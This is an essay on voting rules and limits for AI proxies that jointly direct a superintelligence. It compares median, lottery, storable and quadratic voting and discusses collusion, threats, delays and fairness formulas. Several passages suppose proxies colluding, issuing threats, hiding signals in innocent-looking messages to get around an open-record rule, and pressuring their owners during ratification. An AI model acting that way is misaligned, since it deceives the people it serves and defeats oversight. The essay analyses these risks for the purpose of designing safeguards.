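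## Voting rules and limits for proxies that direct a superintelligence

Voters can usually repeal a bad law, but if they order a superintelligence to release a vaccine that spreads from person to person, they can't undo the release with a later vote.

A superintelligence could also enforce any bargain that citizens told it to. Ana and Ben could trade votes on decisions twenty years apart, and the AI would hold both proxies to the deal. If Ben had accepted the deal under threat, the AI would enforce it just as firmly.

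Votes that direct a superintelligence would attract manipulation on a scale that no city vote does, because the stakes are higher. If an order to the superintelligence were worth $1 trillion to a company, raising its chance of passing by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $10 million. Attacks that look too expensive or too unlikely to work in an ordinary election could be good investments.

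### Trade and threats when promises are reliable

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such a world in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which considers whether people with different moral views could trade their way to a future that each thinks is nearly ideal. In their simplest example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so he starts recycling in exchange for her no longer littering. After advanced AI, a similar deal could give the Milky Way to people with conventional ideas of a good life and the other galaxies to those who want the greatest possible total of wellbeing. Superintelligence would make such deals easier by allowing "iron-clad contracts" and by providing delegates with plenty of time to look for trades.

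How much people gain from bargaining depends on what they want. Someone who values only bliss and someone who values mainly wisdom could share a society whose members have both. Two groups that care most about worship, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other.

Threats could undo these gains. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been part of it. If harm is easier to produce than good, carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. For example, if resources used for cruelty do 100 times as much harm as the good they could otherwise have done, using 1 per cent of all resources that way outweighs the good done with the other 99 per cent. People with the best values may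 also be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in depth, but they doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

Their bargainers control their own resources, while citizens who jointly command one AI control only votes, so Alice would have to win a vote to order the cruelty. Citizens could also tell the AI in advance never to enforce a deal made under threat, but it would then have to recognise threats. When Ana's proxy threatened to vote against Ben's bus route, that was a threat only because Ana didn't mind the route. The ballot itself would have looked like any other no vote.

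MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about majority rule, because a majority could ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which somebody who values only pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

### Rules that give a voter no reason to lie

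The possible answers to some questions have a natural order, such as the highest risk of accident to accept in a reactor. If citizens settle such a question by taking the median of their answers, no voter can get a result they prefer by lying. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports that on these questions, every rule that is strategyproof for single voters also prevents groups from lying in a way that benefits all their members. With the median, a group whose members are all on one side can only push the result further from their own answers by lying, and if a group has members on both sides, any change hurts some of them.

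That protection disappears when voters set several amounts at once. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that taking a separate median for each amount is still strategyproof for individuals but not for groups. Suppose five owners decide how many hours a week the AI spends on medicine, energy and farming. Ana wants 30 hours of medicine only, Ben wants 30 of energy only and Carla wants 30 of farming only. Dan and Eve want none of the three. The median is 0 for every subject. But if Ana, Ben and Carla trade votes by each reporting 10 hours for every subject, all three medians rise to 10. The straight-line distance between the result and each of their ideals falls from 30 hours to about 24, while for Dan and Eve it rises from 0 to about 17.

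Most orders to a superintelligence wouldn't fit on a scale. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that a lottery can remove the incentive to lie in these cases. Officials could put every ballot in a hat, draw one and adopt its first choice. Nadia's proxy would then vote honestly for the garden, because her ballot matters only if officials draw it, and then its first choice wins. Officials could also draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

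Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on complete rankings is a random mixture of two kinds of rule. In the first kind, only one voter's ballot counts. In the second, only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the rule must also never pick one that everyone ranks below another, the only rule left is to choose a voter at random and pick that voter's top option. Gibbard called all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

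Drawing one ballot at random has some appeal for small, frequent decisions, since a group with 10 per cent of the votes gets its way about 10 per cent of the time. It is reckless for irreversible decisions. If one owner in a thousand wants the AI to do something catastrophic, and that option is available in 1,000 separate draws, it has about a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once. Drawing two options and holding a majority vote between them protects against this whenever a majority prefers the other option. With twenty options, however, the public's favourite has only a one in ten chance of being drawn, and both options drawn may be terrible.

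The single-ballot draw also misses good compromises. If three owners each rate their own favourite at 10, each other's favourites at 0 and a compromise at 8, sincere voting gives each an expected 3.3, less than the 8 they would each get from the compromise. They could agree to vote for it, but an owner who breaks the agreement while the others keep it can expect 8.7. Like the vote trade between Ana and Ben, the compromise therefore needs an enforceable deal.

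### Letting owners show how strongly they feel

Majority voting encourages vote trading because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares. Storable votes let an owner act on strong feelings without finding someone to trade with. In a simple version, each owner gets one vote on every question and one bonus vote to add wherever they like. If 40 owners badly want a measure that 60 others mildly oppose, the 40 can add their bonus votes and win by 80 to 60, provided the opponents save theirs. The opponents would need to add 21 bonus votes to defeat the measure.

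People seem to use storable votes reasonably well. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey), participants didn't follow the best strategies, which are hard to calculate, but they did put more votes on the decisions they cared about more, and the groups did nearly as well as theory predicted. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effects of a bonus vote from survey answers. Where a minority felt particularly strongly, it won at least one contest 15 to 30 per cent of the time, and total welfare rose in 85 to 95 per cent of those cases.

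Quadratic voting lets owners buy votes at a rising price. Casting v votes on a question costs v², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Suppose everyone agrees that an extra vote has a chance p of deciding the result. An owner who would gain u from winning then chooses v to make

puv − v²

as large as possible, which gives v = pu/2. Somebody who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, so the totals reflect how much each side stands to gain.

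In the original version of quadratic voting, voters pay with money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) studies a version that gives everyone the same number of credits, so wealthier people can't buy more influence. The credits spent on each option equal the square of the votes cast on it, so an owner who casts four votes for one option, three against another and one for a third spends 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits.

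Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tried out both systems with 647 Californians and four propositions under preparation for the 2016 ballot, including one on bilingual education and one on immigration checks. Participants divided 100 points among the propositions to show how much each mattered. Half then placed a bonus vote, and half used a simplified quadratic system in which they could cast four ordinary votes or a smaller number of heavier ones. All four results matched those of majority voting. To see what might happen in other electorates, the researchers simulated 10,000 elections for each system by resampling the answers:

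| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elections in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible benefit under majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Share of possible benefit under the new system | 85% | 98% |
| Elections with a minority win that lowered total welfare, as a share of those with any minority win | 28% | 36% |

The benefit is the improvement over deciding by coin toss. The first three rows average four assumptions about how people use their votes, and the last row uses the votes participants actually chose. The two systems had different participants, so the columns aren't directly comparable, and the differences in average benefit weren't statistically significant. Still, letting strong feelings count seems to have helped more often than it hurt. Some of the harm came from poor choices. In the quadratic group, 40 per cent put everything into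 a single heavy vote, though in theory only 24 per cent should have. A proxy that knew its owner's feelings could avoid that mistake.

Proxies would also exploit these systems in ways that survey participants couldn't. In the example with 40 supporters and 60 opponents, the opponents' proxies could agree that 21 of them would use their bonus votes, while the other 39 saved theirs for other questions. Someone who controls the agenda could add an alarming proposal just to get opponents to use up their bonus votes before the vote that matters.

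Collusion is a more serious weakness of quadratic voting, and Georgescu and colleagues consider it the method's most concerning disadvantage. One owner needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten owners who cast one vote each need only 10 in total. Georgescu and colleagues also point out that members of a selfish coalition would refuse to take part if it raised their own costs, which rules out some schemes but not the most obvious ones. Two owners who care about different questions can help each other without spending extra credits. With 100 credits each, Ana can cast ten votes on medicine and Ben ten on energy. If both instead spend 50 credits on each question, each casts about seven votes per question, so medicine and energy get about 14 votes each. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) identifies this attack in a cryptocurrency funding programme, where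 it multiplies each colluder's power by √2. With ten owners and ten questions, the same arithmetic gives a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

In the version that uses money, colluders also have a reason to spend more. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) explains that when M people with the same interest act as one, each vote that a member buys benefits all M of them, so the best number of votes for each member becomes M times as large, or Mpu/2. Weyl estimates that three to seven colluders could undermine a referendum in California in a worst case, where they are the people with the most extreme views on one side. But each colluder would save money by buying fewer votes than promised. Allowing for this raises the number to nearly 100 in his example, which might be too many to keep the collusion secret. Weyl also expects other voters' reactions to limit collusion, and he describes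 his calculations as heuristic approximations, not proofs.

Proxies that can make binding deals would remove the temptation to cheat, and they could find 100 people with extreme views in moments. *DAO Decentralization* warns that bribery may also get cheaper, because a buyer can collect many people's cheap first votes instead of paying for one person's expensive hundredth vote. A ban might not stop this, since *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) says collusion in voting seems impossible to avoid.

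| Rule | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Lying on a single scale, even by groups | Strong feelings don't count | Groups make deals across several scales |
| One ballot at random | Lying by one voter | Every other ballot is ignored | A fringe wins an irreversible order |
| Majority vote on two random options | Lying by one voter | The best option is usually left out | Both options are terrible |
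| Storable votes | Indifferent majorities winning everything | Some minority wins do net harm | Blocs coordinate their bonus votes |
| Quadratic voting | Indifferent majorities winning everything | Some minority wins do net harm | Small groups gain power cheaply |

The median is the safest rule for choosing a single amount. For reversible yes-or-no questions, storable votes look better suited to proxies than quadratic voting, because allies can't create extra votes by spreading a bonus vote among themselves. Lotteries should not be used for irreversible decisions.

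### Limits on what proxies may do

Since no voting rule stops every kind of deal, an authority might also restrict the proxies. The strictest limit, a ban on all contact between them, would prevent most vote trades, threats and secret pacts, but owners could still make deals themselves and give their proxies matching instructions. Two copies of the same model might also work out the same trade independently. The ban would also stop Ana, Ben and Carla from agreeing to reject three measures that together leave them all worse off. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) describes a similar conflict in a system for funding public projects, where measures against collusion can also discourage people from building communities. It recommends auditing small groups that receive large sums. An authority could similarly investigate small groups of proxies that vote together and gain unusually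 large benefits.

A less drastic limit would require proxies to post every offer on an open record. The garden and shed supporters could still find each other, and Carla would see a deal against her in time to make a better offer. But proxies could evade the rule by hiding signals in innocent-looking messages. An open record could also strengthen threats, because a proxy that has threatened somebody in front of a million others has a reputation to protect. And it would expose groups like the tenants who feared their landlord.

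Providers could publish their proxies' voting policies, including the default settings and how each model handles uncertainty. Owners could then see how their proxies make decisions, and researchers could test whether the proxies did what their makers claimed. Campaigners would run the same tests to find wording that changes votes. Fully readable policies would also make it easier for proxies to make their votes conditional on each other's programs, which makes both fair deals and extortion more reliable. Providers could reduce both problems by publishing the policies in plain language and giving only independent inspectors access to the working model, but people would then have to trust the inspectors.

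A cap on any one model's share of the votes would limit the damage from a shared mistake, though a fairly low cap still leaves plenty of room for it. If 45 per cent of owners support a measure, and a model with 20 per cent of the votes wrongly votes yes for everyone it represents, the measure gets

0.8 × 45 + 20 = 56 per cent.

Companies could evade the cap by selling one model under several names, so the authority would have to measure how similarly the proxies vote rather than count brands. Also, once the best model has reached the cap, the next person to sign up has to accept a proxy that understands them less well.

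Requiring the AI to wait for owners to ratify each package could protect them from packages they never authorised. But judging by Habermolt's users, few owners would check the packages. Ratification would usually be a formality if silence counted as approval, and almost nothing would pass if silence counted as refusal. It would be more practical to pay a random sample of 1,000 owners to study the package and vote on it. But a briber would then need to bribe only 501 people, so the authority would have to keep the sample's names secret. Ratification would also change the bargaining, because Ana's proxy could demand a larger share by claiming that she would reject anything less, and it might well persuade her to say so.

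### Delays and supermajorities for irreversible orders

Waiting is worth a lot when an order is irreversible and people are still learning about it. Suppose an order has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 30. Acting now is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. If a year's research would reveal whether the order is safe, and the delay would lose 1, waiting is worth 8 − 1 = 7 on average. A majority that compares the order only with doing nothing would vote for it immediately and gain an average of 2 instead of 7.

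A system could require an order to win two votes, a year apart, before the AI carries it out. Planted information and sudden enthusiasm would often lose their effect before the second vote, and opponents would have time to expose a secret deal. The wait would not remove a lasting bias in a popular model. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example by letting an epidemic spread while the AI waits for the second vote.

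A supermajority makes it harder for a narrow or mistaken majority to do permanent damage. In the example with the faulty model, the measure gets 56 per cent of the votes, so a threshold of 60 per cent would stop it. If the faulty model had 30 per cent of the votes, the measure would get 61.5 per cent and pass, so the threshold works much better alongside a cap on each model's share. But a higher threshold also lets any minority large enough to block an order demand concessions in return for its votes.

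A less obvious drawback of supermajority rules is that they can encourage voters to rush. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner, 2012) models voters who can adopt an irreversible project now or postpone the decision and learn more about what they want. The best rule in the model is a supermajority, but it can make individual voters less cautious in the first vote. A project may even pass immediately under a supermajority when it would have failed under a simple majority. One likely reason is that supporters expect the high threshold to be hard to reach again, so they vote for the project while it can pass. Society may also be better off without the option to postpone. Letting supporters easily bring an order back after more research would reduce the temptation to rush.

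Somebody also has to decide which orders are irreversible, and an order's supporters will try to avoid that label. They could split a project into ten steps that each look reversible, even though stopping after the ninth would be ruinous. The superintelligence could probably recognise this better than any official, but letting it classify the orders it receives would give it a say in which ones get the most scrutiny. It would be safer to let the AI, an independent body or a modest share of owners each trigger the stricter procedure, and to let none of them waive it alone. This would delay some harmless orders unnecessarily.

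### Asking the superintelligence for a fair settlement

Proxies might not need to negotiate. Owners could state their preferences, and the superintelligence could compute a settlement that is fair to everyone. Proxies would then have no chance to make threats, and nobody would gain from having the tougher negotiator.

Philosophers have designed something similar for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that such a person should imagine a parliament of moral theories, and developed the idea with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner and has a parliament of 100:

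| Delegates | Their view | What they permit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Only human welfare counts | Pork pie |
| 30 | Pigs count but clams don't | Linguine with clams |
| 10 | All animals count | Lentil curry |
| 20 | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or curry |

The largest group, with 40 delegates, would give Kira the pork pie, which the other 60 strongly oppose. Newberry and Ord prefer what they call proportional-chances voting. Delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes or propose compromises. Each then casts one vote, and a lottery gives every option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Forty votes would give the pie a 40 per cent chance, so its opponents have good reason to offer its supporters something in return for dropping it. Even a majority has to bargain with small groups. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, which hardly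 any of them like best but none strongly oppose, though the example isn't detailed enough to prove it.

Like Gibbard's hat, Newberry and Ord's lottery could still pick an option that almost everyone hates. They avoid this by having the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. This works because the delegates are imaginary, so Kira can suppose that they don't know. Newberry and Ord accept that real members of parliament would work out the deception, at least over time. Proxies would too, and a majority that knew would have no reason to compromise.

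A superintelligence could get round this by simulating the whole parliament. It could tell citizens exactly how the procedure works, and only the simulated delegates would believe in the lottery. Citizens who know the procedure, however, could lie about what they want. Newberry and Ord set that problem aside by assuming that their delegates don't exploit it, but nobody can assume this about millions of real people. A group with 1 per cent of the votes could make a threat just by claiming to want something that would leave everyone else 1,000 units worse off. The simulated delegates would think it had a 1 per cent chance of happening, and would concede up to 10 units to make the group change its vote.

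Deciding how many questions to settle at once is also a problem. If the parliament settles them one at a time, it can end up with a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some other series. Settling everything together avoids this, but Newberry and Ord think the calculation would be hopelessly complex for a person. A superintelligence could handle much larger bundles, but proxies would then have to guess most of their owners' preferences, because the owners would never have considered those combinations of orders.

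An AI could skip the imaginary delegates and apply a fairness formula directly. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla rate three plans, and 0 is what each gets if there is no settlement:

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Product | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 9 | 1 | **20** | 90 | 1 |
| Centre | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | **168** | 3 |
| South | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | **5** |

Adding up the ratings favours North, which produces the most total benefit. Nash's bargaining solution, extended to three people, multiplies the ratings and favours Centre. A rule that prioritises whoever does worst favours South. All three rules have serious defenders, and a more intelligent AI wouldn't settle the choice by finding a mathematical error in two of them. When people are deciding about something divisible, they could also use proportional shares. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*,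 by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses this approach for someone who splits donations among the charities that different moral theories recommend. Citizens could divide the AI's working hours the same way, but not a decision about whether to release a vaccine.

Every formula in the table also gives someone a reason to lie, so stopping the proxies from negotiating has shifted the strategic behaviour to the questionnaire. If the AI adds the ratings, Carla can report 0 for North and Centre and 10 for South, which then wins by 20 to 19. If it multiplies them, she can lower her rating for Centre to 1, which cuts Centre's product to 56 and again makes South win. If it maximises the lowest rating, Ana can claim that South is worth only 2 to her, and the AI picks Centre.

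Casella and Sanchez note that adding up ratings that run from 0 to 1 for each person is fragile when people misreport, and that giving everyone the same budget of points partly solves this. With a budget, Carla can't exaggerate everything at once, but she can still move points from plans she likes moderately to the one she wants to win.

The superintelligence might detect her lie from her emails, her purchases and what she says to her friends. If it corrected her answers, she would lose control over her own vote, and the AI would need to watch everybody closely to be fair to all. It would also be acting as a trustee, which leaves much room for error. More modestly, the AI could suggest a few settlements, show what each formula recommends, and leave the choice to a vote. That would bring back some strategic voting, but citizens could at least see who gained from which idea of fairness.

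Citizens would have to choose the formula, or choose who chooses it, and they would know roughly which formula would favor them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the result of any bargaining depends on who has power, what happens without an agreement, and when the bargaining takes place. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life might be easy to satisfy today, but once rich might want more of everything and be much less willing to compromise. Agreeing on a formula early, before anyone knows which decisions it will settle, would make it harder to pick one for selfish reasons. But that is also when people would understand the AI least, so citizens would need a way to change the formula later, with a voting threshold high enough that the winners of one settlement couldn't rewrite it for the next.
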